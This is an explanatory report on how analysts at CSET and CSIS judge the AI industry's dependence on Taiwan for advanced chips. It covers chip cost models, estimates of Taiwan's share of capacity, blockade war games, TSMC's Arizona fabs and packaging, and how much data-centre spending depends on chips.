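# How CSET and CSIS analysts describe the risk of relying on Taiwan for AI chips

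## Why do these analysts think AI depends on the most advanced chips?

Modern AI systems run on AI chips, processors specialised for the calculations AI needs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the newest ones. Most of its advanced factories are in Taiwan, an island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), two research institutes in Washington, have written about this dependence since 2019.

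CSET, part of Georgetown University, opened in 2019 to study what new technologies, especially AI, mean for national security, and chips were among its earliest subjects. CSIS was founded in 1962 and covers most of foreign and defence policy, so several of its programmes write about chips. The Wadhwani AI Center covers AI chips and export controls (legal limits on selling chips or chipmaking machines abroad), as in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Renewing American Innovation covers chipmaking in the United States, and the China Power Project covers Beijing's options against Taiwan. Authors at both institutes speak for themselves, and neither institute has a position of its own on Taiwan.

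Concern about relying on Taiwan's chips makes most sense if older chips are not good enough for AI. CSET's *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, makes the most detailed case that they are not. To follow it, readers need to know a little about how companies make AI chips.

### How companies make an AI chip

*How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the three stages of making an AI chip: design, fabrication and packaging.

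Firms such as Nvidia, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) dominate the market, design the chips. Their engineers decide what a chip should do, write an abstract model of its circuits, and use specialised software to turn the model into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip. Nvidia has no factory of its own to manufacture the chips. Its engineers design each chip for a particular node, or generation of chipmaking technology, using a kit of technical rules that the factory supplies. Nodes are named in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer generation.

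Fabrication happens in a factory called a fab. Machines coat a disc of very pure silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etch away material to leave the pattern. They repeat this cycle with different materials, first to form the transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) and then to lay the metal wiring that connects them. The process takes hundreds of steps. A foundry is a company that makes chips other firms have designed. TSMC is the foundry for nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the finest patterns.

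In the packaging stage, workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, test them, and enclose the good ones. AI chips need advanced packaging, a more demanding process that joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. TSMC does this too, and for Nvidia's H100 it mounts the GPU alongside six memory stacks. The memory itself comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and it makes up a large part of the chip's cost. In its cost breakdown of a later Nvidia chip, the B200, Epoch AI counted two large processor chips from TSMC and 192 gigabytes of memory at around $15 a gigabyte, or nearly $2,900 for the memory.

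### The argument from cost

Khan and Mann argue that the same calculations would cost so much more and take so much longer on old chips that nobody relying on them could stay at the frontier of AI. They do not claim that AI is impossible on old chips.

Part of the reason is that advanced chips have smaller transistors, which switch faster and use less energy, and more of them fit on a chip. From the 1960s to the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Khan and Mann think the trend is slowing because the parts of a transistor are now only a few atoms wide and each new generation costs more to develop, but they think the gains are still large enough to matter.

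The slowdown also made specialised designs more attractive. While ordinary processors were improving quickly, few buyers had reason to pay for a chip that did only one kind of job well. AI calculations suit such a chip because they are repetitive, predictable and mostly independent of one another, so the chip can do many at once, while an ordinary processor works largely in sequence. Designers also save transistors by using less precise numbers, which are precise enough for AI, and save time by keeping data close to the circuits that use it. Khan and Mann estimate that AI chips are tens to thousands of times more efficient than ordinary processors at these calculations. They calculate that a thousandfold gain equals 26 years of improvement at the pace of Moore's law.

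A shorter paper, CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter* (2020), multiplies the two effects together. Newer nodes make a chip at least 10 times more cost-effective over a three-year life, and specialised design adds a factor of 10 to 1,000, for a combined factor of 100 to 10,000. The combined figure compares a new AI chip with an old general-purpose processor. Companies cut off from the newest fabs could still design AI chips but would have to make them on older nodes, so the tenfold figure is the relevant one for a loss of supply from Taiwan.

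The shorter paper defines state-of-the-art chips as 16 nm or smaller, which at the time included the four newest generations. The tenfold penalty for using older chips therefore applies to chips from before those four generations. Using chips just one generation behind the newest would carry a much smaller penalty.

### Working through the cost model

The tenfold estimate comes from a model that Khan and Mann built to compare the cost of buying and running the same computing power on different nodes. According to 3DTested's *TSMC’s Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed*, the model's reference point is a hypothetical 5 nm chip with 90.7 billion transistors and an area of 610 square millimetres, about the size of Nvidia's P100. Khan and Mann then estimate what the same number of transistors would cost on each older node. All the figures are estimates for 2020, and TSMC does not publish its prices.

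| | 16/12 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2020 |
| Investment needed to process one wafer a year | $11,220 | $16,746 |
| Investment used up per wafer in 2020 | $993 | $4,235 |
| Other costs and profit per wafer | $2,990 | $12,753 |
| Foundry's price per wafer | $3,984 | $16,988 |
| Foundry's price per chip | $331 | $238 |

In the 5 nm column, building enough factory capacity to process one wafer a year costs $16,746. The model assumes that a fab loses 25.29% of its remaining value each year, so $4,235 of that investment goes into each wafer. In TSMC's accounts for 2004 to 2018, such depreciation came to 24.93% of revenue. Dividing $4,235 by 0.2493 gives a wafer price of about $16,988. The 16/12 nm wafer is far cheaper mainly because its production lines were several years old and had already lost much of their value.

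A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16/12 nm wafer, but each hypothetical chip costs 28% less because the newer wafer packs transistors more densely. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives about 71 chips per 5 nm wafer, compared with about 12 per 16/12 nm wafer.

The 28% saving on the purchase price accounts for only a small part of the tenfold gap, and the rest comes from running the chips. AI chips in a data centre work around the clock for years, and Khan and Mann argue that the larger, slower and more power-hungry transistors of old chips run up energy costs that "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels". Electricity makes up a larger share of the total cost for older nodes, and for the oldest the gap is wider than tenfold. *Computational Power and AI*, a guide from the AI Now Institute (Vipra and West, 2023), cites Khan and Mann's figure that leading-node AI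 chips are 33 times more cost-effective than trailing-node ones.

The model shows almost no such difference between neighbouring generations. A 7 nm chip cost $233 in 2020, slightly less than a 5 nm chip, and the 5 nm node used about 30% less power at the same speed. The loss to a buyer who can't get the newest chips therefore depends heavily on how old the replacements are.

Scotten Jones, whose company sells cost models to the chip industry and so competes with free estimates, reviewed the model's method step by step. Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, objected that Khan and Mann apply the same ratios to every node, although profit margins are lower on new processes and higher on old ones. He also thought the 25.29% depreciation rate made no sense. TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten, so even a brand-new 5 nm line loses less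 than 20% of its value a year. He concluded that the model's prices are too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. His criticism of the wafer prices is fair, but it does little to weaken the main argument, because the case for new chips gets stronger if they cost less than Khan and Mann thought and old chips cost more.

### What has changed since 2020

Khan and Mann wrote that training a leading AI system could take a month and cost $100 million, which was at the high end for the time. Vipra and West collected estimates that the final training run for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from the same year, cost between $500,000 and $4.6 million. Their figures for GPT-4, released in 2023, are about $50 million for the final run and probably more than $100 million including trial and error.

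*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9 times a year, reaching about $7 billion, while their power needs doubled every year. A supercomputer is used for many training runs, so its price isn't comparable to the cost of a single run. Still, this growth makes the cost argument more pressing. A laboratory might find the money to pay ten times as much for a $5 million training run, but hardly anyone could do so at the scale of billions, and there might not be enough electricity.

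Other CSET authors, Lohn and Musser (2022), judged in *AI and Compute* that such growth could not continue for long. They noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times more computing power than the model that popularised deep learning in 2012. If computing power became less important to progress in future, the supply of new chips would matter less too. The supercomputer data show little sign of a slowdown so far, as the performance of the leading machines was still doubling every nine months.

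In the same data, leading supercomputers gained about equally from having more chips and from having better ones (1.6 times a year each). Builders without better chips could in principle buy more old ones, but they would need room, power and money for them, and almost all the gains in energy efficiency came from newer chips. Those gains are per calculation, but *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out that each new chip tends to draw more power and cost more than the one before.

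Older chips have nonetheless stayed useful for longer than one might expect from Khan and Mann, who call frontier work without state-of-the-art chips "virtually impossible". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, observed that AI companies have kept earlier generations of chips in frontier training for roughly four years. By IFP's count, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, in December 2025. Inference, the everyday running of a trained model, has even looser requirements. Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro argued that more chips can often substitute for better ones, and that new software had made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times faster than at its launch (Fortune, 2025).

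These observations fit the model better than they fit the strongest wording used to describe it. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, a new chip offers about five times the performance per dollar of a four-year-old design, and a tenfold gap takes nearly six years to open. Not all of this improvement comes from smaller transistors. Nvidia's Hopper chips and their successor, Blackwell, both use TSMC's 4 nm technology, so the improvement between them owes more to design and packaging. An older Nvidia chip that is still good enough also leaves its buyer dependent on Taiwan if TSMC made it. Vipra and West reported that in 2023 no other company could fabricate the H100, the main Hopper chip.

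### Concentration as an advantage

Khan and Mann leave the details of the supply chain to other CSET papers, and the danger of relying on Taiwan is not their subject. Their cost model draws on TSMC's accounts and factories, but when they summarize who controls the fabs advanced enough to make AI chips, they mention Taiwanese firms only alongside American and South Korean ones. Because that summary groups fabs by the nationality of the company, it doesn't show how much production is in Taiwan.

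Their concern was China's access to the chips. Khan and Mann write that the concentration of production in the United States and a few allied democracies "provides an opportunity for export control policies". CSET's shorter paper, *Why AI Chips Matter*, is more emphatic. It estimates that only 8.5% of the world's chip factory capacity could make state-of-the-art AI chips, and treats this scarcity as a strategic asset. It suggests that if the allies acted together to limit China's access to the technology, they could keep China from making such chips for at least a decade. This account treats China catching up as the danger and does not consider a war or blockade that cuts the allies off from their own supplier.

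In an earlier CSET memo, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (2019), Khan called AI chips a textbook case of strategic dependency, in which a country that buys from a few foreign suppliers bears the "potential economic and security costs of being cut off". He had China in mind as the buyer, but the reasoning applies to any importer. American companies also buy their most advanced chips from abroad, and if older chips are as poor a substitute as Khan and Mann calculate, losing the Taiwanese supply would be expensive for them too.

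## How much of the world's advanced chipmaking do they place in Taiwan?

CSET and CSIS analysts put Taiwan's share of chipmaking at anywhere from 12% to almost all. They mostly agree about the facts but measure different things: the value of the whole chip industry, the number of fabs, American imports, or capacity at the newest nodes. They also differ on whether to count a fab under the country where it is located or the one where its owner is headquartered.

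### Twelve percent of the industry

The lowest figure comes from CSET's *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021). Using mostly 2019 data, they split the industry into eight segments and estimated how much of the industry's value each segment adds, then each country's share of every segment. Taiwan's overall share is the average of its segment shares, weighted by the value each segment adds.

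| Segment | Share of the industry's value | Taiwan's share of the segment | Points added to Taiwan's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 19% | 7.3 |
| Chip design | 29.8% | 6% | 1.8 |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 29% | 2.8 |
| Blank wafers | 2.5% | 16% | 0.4 |
| Tools for packaging and testing | 2.4% | 3% | 0.1 |
| Fab tools, design software and licensed designs | 17.3% | 1% or less | about 0 |
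| Total | 100% | | about 12 |

Fabrication accounts for more than half of Taiwan's overall share (38.4 × 0.19 = 7.3 points). Taiwanese firms sell almost no fab tools or design software, which lowers the overall share.

An average like this measures how much of the industry's value a country's firms add. It is a poor guide to what would happen if they stopped producing, because every chip has to pass through every step. For example, American firms have 96% of the market for chip design software. That software adds only 1.5% of the industry's value, but nobody can design a modern chip without it.

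Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) (2021) give a starker example from materials, the etching gas C4F6. Its worldwide sales were about $250 million in 2019, but BCG and SIA estimate that losing any one of the three largest suppliers could cost flash memory makers $10 billion to $18 billion in revenue.

The 12% also depends on how much of the industry's value CSET assigns to each segment. BCG and SIA put Taiwan at 9% for the same year. They assign 56% of the value to design and only 19% to fabrication, about half of CSET's figure for fabrication. Taiwan's share of fabrication is about the same in both reports, but under BCG and SIA's weights it adds only 3.8 points to Taiwan's total.

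In the CSET report, the shares rise quickly as the category narrows. The 19% for fabrication covers every kind of chip, including memory (32% of the world's fab capacity) and simple one-component parts (12%). Foundries that make logic chips account for 28% of capacity. TSMC alone had 54% of that foundry market, and an even larger share at the leading edge. TSMC, Samsung and Intel together controlled virtually all of the world's capacity at 10 nm and below, but Khan and colleagues do not say how much each had.

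### Headquarters and location

For those CSET shares, Khan and colleagues assign each fab to its owner's home country, so Intel's fabs in Ireland and Israel count as American and TSMC's fab in Arizona counts as Taiwanese. They concede that headquarters "may not fully capture national competitiveness", but the rule suits their purpose of finding the steps where the United States and its allies have leverage over China.

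Location is a better measure than ownership of the risk from a war, a blockade or an earthquake. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off any foreign-owned fab on the island, while TSMC's fab in Arizona could keep running as long as its supplies and support from Taiwan lasted.

Whether capacity is counted by plant location or by company headquarters made less difference in 2020, because the main chipmaking firms kept most of their capacity at home. It matters more as TSMC and Samsung build abroad. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a book by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, includes a forecast from the market research firm TrendForce that Samsung will have about 34% and TSMC about 16% of advanced capacity in the United States in 2030. Counting by headquarters would credit about half of that capacity to South Korea and Taiwan.

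### Fabs and imports

CSIS analysts have used two rougher measures. In *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2023), Akhil Thadani and Gregory Allen counted fabs, using data from the industry association SEMI. U.S. companies had 61 fabs able to process 12-inch wafers, more than the approximately 44 owned by Taiwanese companies.

Thadani and Allen warn that the number of fabs is "generally a poor measure of production capacity". They use it as an "imperfect proxy" because capacity is hard to establish with confidence. Fabs differ in how fast their equipment runs and how many of their chips are defective. Wafer size is also only a rough sign of modern technology. Newer fabs nearly always use large wafers, but according to BCG and SIA, foundries also use 12-inch wafers for nodes as old as 60 nm. The American lead is therefore weak evidence of capacity to make AI chips, which Thadani and Allen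 think require nodes of 16 nm or smaller.

The second measure is trade. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), by Evan Brown, Michael Gary, Kate Koren and Philip Luck, estimates that 44.2% of the logic chips the United States imports come from Taiwan. The paper uses this figure as a stand-in for chips in data centres and says it "could well be an underestimate". Koren had written two months earlier that GPUs are made and packaged almost entirely in Taiwan. Both statements can be true because GPUs are only one kind of logic chip.

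Import figures also miss many chips, because about 80% of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other goods, and customs records list them as those goods. If a factory in Mexico puts a Taiwanese GPU into a server, the GPU enters the country as part of a Mexican server. The United States used an estimated $156 billion of chips in 2024 but recorded only $40 billion of chip imports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*. After allowing for domestic production, the paper estimates that around $50 billion of net chip imports arrived inside other products.

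### Where the 92% figure comes from

The most widely repeated figure, that Taiwan makes about 92% of the world's most advanced chips, comes from BCG and SIA, not CSET or CSIS. They published it in April 2021, using data from SEMI's database of fabs. It measures Taiwan's share of 2019 capacity to make logic chips at nodes below 10 nm, based on where the fabs stood. South Korea had the other 8%. This category made up only 2% of the world's capacity for all chips. In the same data, Taiwan had 20% of all chip capacity and about 40% of logic chip capacity.

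The United States has no share in this category, although CSET lists Intel among the three leading firms. The difference is mostly due to the reports' cutoffs. CSET includes chips at 10 nm *and* below, while BCG and SIA include only those *below* 10 nm. Intel's newest chips at the time were on a node it called 10 nm, so CSET counted them and the 92% figure left them out. Node names are a poor guide to how these chips compare, since Khan and colleagues judged Intel's 10 nm chips competitive with TSMC's 7 nm ones. When BCG and SIA describe "10 nanometers or below" in their text, they name the same three firms as CSET.

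Intel's capacity therefore explains the apparent conflict, but neither report gives a separate figure for Intel's 10 nm capacity, so there is no way to calculate how far it would lower the 92%. BCG and SIA include it in their 10 to 22 nm category, which had four times as much capacity as the category below 10 nm. The United States had 43% of the 10 to 22 nm capacity and Taiwan had 28%. Combining the two categories gives Taiwan about 41% of capacity at 22 nm and below, and the United States about 34%. That range is too wide to describe AI chips, but it shows how much the 92% depends on the cutoff.

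The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), which represents American chip companies, repeated the figure in a filing that asked the US government for manufacturing incentives. The filing kept the words "below 10 nanometers" and "logic". Boston Consulting Group's web summary, *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, left out "logic" and applied the 92% to all semiconductor manufacturing below 10 nanometers. The omission matters for AI chips, which also depend on South Korean memory.

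The 2019 figure is also out of date. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a report by BCG and SIA, repeats the exercise with 2022 data and the same cutoff. Taiwan's share had dropped to 69% and South Korea's had risen to 31%, according to TrendForce's summary. The United States still had none. Taiwan's share fell 23 points in three years, but the category was so small in 2019 that a few new production lines in South Korea could have shifted the shares a long way.

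Many writers still use the older number. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) compared Taiwan's 92% with an American share of 0% in 2022, though the two figures come from different years. In 2026 the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, still described the United States as relying on one market for "over 90%" of critical chips. That might be right for GPUs, but it is no longer right for capacity below 10 nm.

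### Taiwan's share in late 2026

TrendForce's 2023 figures appear to be the latest on existing capacity by location, and all newer figures are forecasts. Semiconductor Digest reports that TrendForce put Taiwan's share of advanced capacity, defined as 16 nm and below, at 68% in 2023, compared with 12% for the United States, 11% for South Korea and 8% for China. Taiwan's share was close to 80% for processes that use extreme ultraviolet machines. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports that TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of advanced capacity to fall to 60% by 2027. If the decline has been steady, that share is about 62% at the end of 2026.

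Data on individual companies support a similar figure. TrendForce forecast that in the last quarter of 2025 TSMC would have 69% of the advanced capacity of the three main producers, with 21% for Samsung and 10% for Intel. Taiwan's economics ministry expects 85% of TSMC's advanced capacity to be on the island in 2030. The share is probably higher now, since TSMC's Arizona site is still growing. Multiplying 69% by 85% gives about 59%, so TSMC's fabs in Taiwan probably have between 59% and 69% of the three firms' advanced capacity.

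These numbers are uncertain, however. In a series from January 2026, which Tung reproduces, TrendForce put the American share at 18% in 2021, well above the 12% it had earlier reported for 2023. The share is unlikely to have fallen that much in two years, so TrendForce probably changed its method. Its forecasts have also changed. SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reported the 28% as TrendForce's estimate for 2030, and a month later TrendForce's figure was 24%.

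Longer-range forecasts all show Taiwan's share falling, but by different amounts. TrendForce expects 56% at 16 nm and below in 2030. The Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a Taiwanese research body, expects 61% at 6 nm and below in 2029. ITRI assumes that companies will finish every announced fab on schedule. Intel and Samsung have already had delays, and further delays would leave Taiwan with a larger share. Varadarajan and colleagues forecast the lowest share, 47% below 10 nm in 2032.

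TSMC's share of foundry revenue has risen in the meantime, reaching 70.4% in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan. But revenue depends on prices as well as volume, and it includes what TSMC earns from fabs abroad. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC's share to be just 44% in 2026 on a broader measure that also covers packaging, testing and companies that make their own chips.

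| Figure | Year | What it counts | Assigned by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | mostly 2019 | Value added across the chip industry | Headquarters | Khan and colleagues |
| 19% | mostly 2019 | Fabrication of all chips | Headquarters | Khan and colleagues |
| 44.2% | published 2026 | US imports of logic chips | Country of export | CSIS |
| 54% (TSMC) | mostly 2019 | Logic foundry market | Headquarters | Khan and colleagues |
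| 92% | 2019 | Logic capacity below 10 nm | Location | BCG and SIA |
| 69% | 2022 | Logic capacity below 10 nm | Location | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| 68% | 2023 | Capacity at 16 nm and below | Location | Semiconductor Digest |
| Nearly 80% | 2023 | Capacity using extreme ultraviolet machines | Location | Semiconductor Digest |
| 70.4% (TSMC) | late 2025 | Foundry revenue | Headquarters | Focus Taiwan |
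| 56% | 2030 (forecast) | Capacity at 16 nm and below | Location | Tung |

The figure of nearly 80% is probably the closest to Taiwan's share of AI chips, which none of these figures measures directly. TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips with extreme ultraviolet machines, and a 16 nm cutoff includes much older technology. Even 80% may be too low, because the world total includes Samsung's fabs whether or not designers of AI chips use them, and most of those designers have chosen TSMC.

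TSMC has made 4 nm chips in Arizona since late 2024, which puts some advanced chipmaking outside Taiwan. Tung names Nvidia among the customers. But those chips still need advanced packaging, and according to Tung's June 2026 edition, TSMC was still applying for permits for its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona.

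## What do they say AI would lose if Taiwan's chips stopped coming?

AI companies would lose most of their new chips, but the chips already in data centres would keep running. CSET and CSIS analysts have studied how the supply might stop, what could replace it and how much money is at stake, but none appears to have estimated how long the loss would delay AI development.

### How the supply could stop

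CSIS has tested an invasion and a blockade in war games, where players make each side's decisions and rules determine the results. *Wargaming A Chinese Invasion* (Cancian 2023) reports on 24 runs of an invasion. Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing in most of them, but the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy. Even a successful defence could therefore leave the world without Taiwan's chips.

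A blockade could stop chip production without damaging any fabs, because Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel. The main CSIS study of this danger is *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham. In their 2028 scenario, China declares a zone around Taiwan and orders every ship entering it to stop at a Chinese port for inspection. They take no position on how likely this is.

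The study defines four levels of force for each side. China's range from coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to missile strikes on Taiwan, Japan and American forces. The other side's range from Taiwan defending only its own waters to the United States attacking the Chinese mainland. The project staff played 21 games, each covering 20 weeks, with the levels fixed. Outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, played five more in which they could escalate as they chose. For each week, the model estimated how many ships were available, how much cargo got through, and how that affected Taiwan's electricity and industry.

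Before playing these games, the authors worked out what would happen if nothing got through at all.

| Week | Fuel that has run out | Electricity compared with normal | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | Close to normal | Normal |
| 3 | Natural gas | 73% | Normal |
| 9 | Gas and coal | 24% | Almost none |
| 21 | Gas, coal and oil | 17% | None |

Chip production in the model holds up until week 9 largely because Cancian and his co-authors assume that Taiwan's government would cut electricity to other industries before chip and electronics factories. When electricity falls to 40% of normal, the factories' supply drops by 44% so that homes keep a minimum. At 20%, the factories get only 8% of their usual electricity. Cancian and his co-authors also assume that aircraft can still carry finished chips out and some hazardous chemicals in. If flights stopped, customers would stop receiving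 chips long before Taiwan ran out of coal.

Two extra weeks of fuel and a rationing plan would delay the damage considerably, with chip production falling to half in week 12 and most economic activity stopping in week 18. If Taiwan instead follows its plans to rely more on natural gas, the same declines come in weeks 3 and 7. The main case may be too optimistic because it includes Taiwan's last nuclear plant, which closed in May 2025 as the study neared completion.

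In the games, some ships always got through. When China only boarded ships and Taiwan's navy and air force fought back, electricity never fell below 61%, and life on the island was back to normal by week 14. Under the model's rules, the fabs would hardly have suffered. When China used submarines and mines and Taiwan kept its forces close to home, electricity fell to about 30% of demand by week 8 and stayed there. In another game, American warships escorted convoys through Chinese attacks, and the two sides lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. Electricity dropped to 35% but recovered within the 20 weeks, according to the briefing in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025).

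The press sometimes made these results sound more uniform than they were. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reported that Taiwan's electricity could fall to 20% of normal, the level at which all manufacturing stops, but that figure comes from the study's analysis of supplying Taiwan by air alone.

### What the Arizona factories could replace

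TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, could keep making chips during a blockade of Taiwan for as long as its supplies lasted. It produces a share of working 4 nm chips comparable to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. But AI companies share the fab with other customers. Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

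A bigger problem is advanced packaging. Kate Koren of CSIS wrote in March 2026 that wafers from Arizona still went to Taiwan for this step, and that American packaging and memory plants were unlikely to open before 2028. In July, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) found the same gap for Nvidia's Blackwell chips made in Arizona.

Koren's account was still accurate in early December 2026. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant this year, but GeekRadar notes that the company has not said which chips the plant will handle or when. Amkor, an American packaging company, is likely to be ready sooner. It plans to start production in Arizona in early 2028, according to SemiMedia. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reported that Amkor signed a ten-year agreement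 with TSMC in June. In September, Amkor announced that it would almost triple the size of its site because customers had already committed to more space than the first phase would provide.

Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, adds dates for installing equipment in the next two fabs. Together, these sources give the following timetable.

| Arizona plant | Stage | Target |
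|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first fab (4 nm) | In production | Reached in late 2024 |
| TSMC's second fab (3 nm) | Equipment due from late 2026 | Production in the second half of 2027 |
| Amkor's packaging plant | Under construction | Production in early 2028 |
| Amkor's expansion | Construction due to start in late 2027 | Building complete by the end of 2029 |
| TSMC's third fab (2 nm and newer) | Equipment due in September 2027 | Production by the end of the decade |
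| TSMC's packaging plant | Early construction | No date in the December announcement |

If Taiwan stopped production now, TSMC could still make processors for Nvidia in Arizona but could not package them into finished AI chips there. Packaging plants in other countries might take on some of the work, though none of these sources estimates how much. From 2028, the packaging gap should begin to close for chips that TSMC can make in Arizona. For 3 nm chips, TSMC's customers will depend on Taiwan until the second Arizona fab starts up, and probably for much of their supply after that.

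An emergency programme to build fabs in the United States would not help quickly. CSIS researchers found that American fabs take more than three years on average to get from permitting to first production, about a year and a half longer than fabs in Taiwan.

### Whether other chipmakers could fill the gap

AI companies were already competing for TSMC's capacity when John VerWey, who has also written about chip policy for CSET, wrote *The Other AI Hardware Problem* for Semi-Literate around 2021. The essay describes how Google, Nvidia and the start-up Cerebras all used TSMC for their best-known AI chips. Even Intel, which had its own fabs, used TSMC to make chips for Habana Labs, an AI chip company it had bought for $2 billion, because Intel's own new processes were years late.

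VerWey also looked at 23 start-ups designing AI chips. Of the 16 whose manufacturer he could identify, 11 used TSMC and three used the American foundry GlobalFoundries. He called TSMC a "kingmaker" because start-ups that got TSMC to make their chips tended to raise more money later. TSMC sold its capacity to companies that could pay for it, whatever the technical merit of their designs, so small firms had to bid against Nvidia, AMD and Apple.

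In a crisis, the obvious alternatives would be Samsung and Intel. Together they have about half as much advanced capacity as TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, so they could replace at most about half of the lost production, and only by dropping all their existing customers. The share replaced might be higher for AI chips, because AI companies could outbid makers of phones and laptops. But not all of the capacity is modern enough for the newest AI chips, and CSET and CSIS don't estimate how many AI chips the two companies could supply.

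Moving a chip to another manufacturer also takes time. Nvidia could not send its TSMC designs to Samsung, because each design follows one factory's rules. Redesigning a chip could take a year or longer, and the new manufacturer would then have to produce, package and test it, so large numbers of redesigned chips would probably not arrive during the first year of a crisis. A company that already had a chip in production at Samsung or Intel could get more of them sooner, if it could get the capacity.

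Chips from older nodes could support some everyday uses of AI, but they would be a poor basis for training the largest models. Only four of the 11 start-ups using TSMC had access to its 7 nm process, then its newest. The others used 16 nm and 28 nm, which VerWey noted were also available from SMIC, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and GlobalFoundries. But SMIC is Chinese and UMC is Taiwanese, so a conflict over Taiwan would probably leave American buyers with only GlobalFoundries. Chips from older nodes would also cost far more to run, as CSET's 2020 cost model showed.

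### How much data-centre spending depends on chips

Chips account for about 54 cents of every dollar spent on American data centres, according to the CSIS brief on tariffs from May 2026. In its estimate, servers make up 52% of the cost of a data centre. Chips are 81% of a server's value in traditional data centres and up to 87% in those built for AI, which comes to about 45 cents. Storage equipment is another 12% of the cost, and chips are about 80% of that, which adds roughly 9 cents. The $2.7 trillion of construction planned by 2030 would therefore include more than $1.4 trillion of chips.

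These figures are consistent with one another, but the brief's estimates of tariff costs are not. The brief assumes that the United States imports 60% of the chips it uses, so a 100% tariff on those imports would add about $0.86 trillion to the cost of the data centres (60% of $1.44 trillion). The brief instead gives $1.44 trillion, which would be right only if every chip were imported. In a second scenario, which exempts Taiwan, it calculates that a 100% tariff would apply to 15.8% of chips but then raises the chip bill by 31.6%, twice what that tariff would add. Another reason to treat these totals with care is that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which supported the research, represents technology companies that would pay less if tariffs stayed low.

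The 54 cents is a share of spending, so it does not measure how much AI would lose without Taiwan. It includes memory and storage chips, many of which come from other countries. But an AI data centre cannot work without AI processors, however much its owner has spent on the building, power supply and cooling. Losing the Taiwanese processors could make much of the other spending useless until replacements arrived.

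Another CSIS report, *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, which OpenAI helped to fund, comes closer to describing the effects on AI companies. It estimates that data centres will need the equivalent of 80 million to 160 million Nvidia H100s by 2030. To reach that range, production of leading-edge chips would have to grow by 72% to 96% every year. The report warns that even minor bottlenecks could lead to "cost spikes, shortages, and forced recalibrations of AI model deployment strategies". The last of these means that companies might have to change which models they offer and how widely. The report does not estimate the effects of losing all of Taiwan's production.

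### Installed chips and new deliveries

If Taiwan's chips stopped coming, companies could keep running their models and training new ones on the chips they own, but they would lose the growth they had planned. That loss would be large in a fast-growing industry. In the high CSIS scenario, the number of installed chips grows by 96% a year, so the next year's deliveries are almost as large as everything already installed.

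An example with invented numbers, not taken from CSET or CSIS, shows how the delay builds up. Suppose companies have 100 units of computing power and expect to add 100 more each year. Deliveries then fall by 90% for two years because of a crisis, and return to normal immediately afterward.

| Years since the crisis began | Units without a crisis | Units with the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
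| 1 | 200 | 110 |
| 2 | 300 | 120 |
| 2.8 | 380 | 200 |

Companies would reach 200 units after one year if there were no crisis. In the crisis, they receive only 10 units a year for two years, which brings them to 120. The remaining 80 take 0.8 years at the normal rate, so companies reach 200 units after 2.8 years, a delay of 1.8 years.

A slower recovery would lengthen the delay. If deliveries ran at half the normal rate throughout the third year, companies would have 170 units at the end of that year and reach 200 after 3.3 years. The delay would be shorter if manufacturers later produced more than planned. The example leaves out chips that fail or wear out, which would matter more when owners could not replace them.

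### Why a delay in chips is not an equal delay in AI

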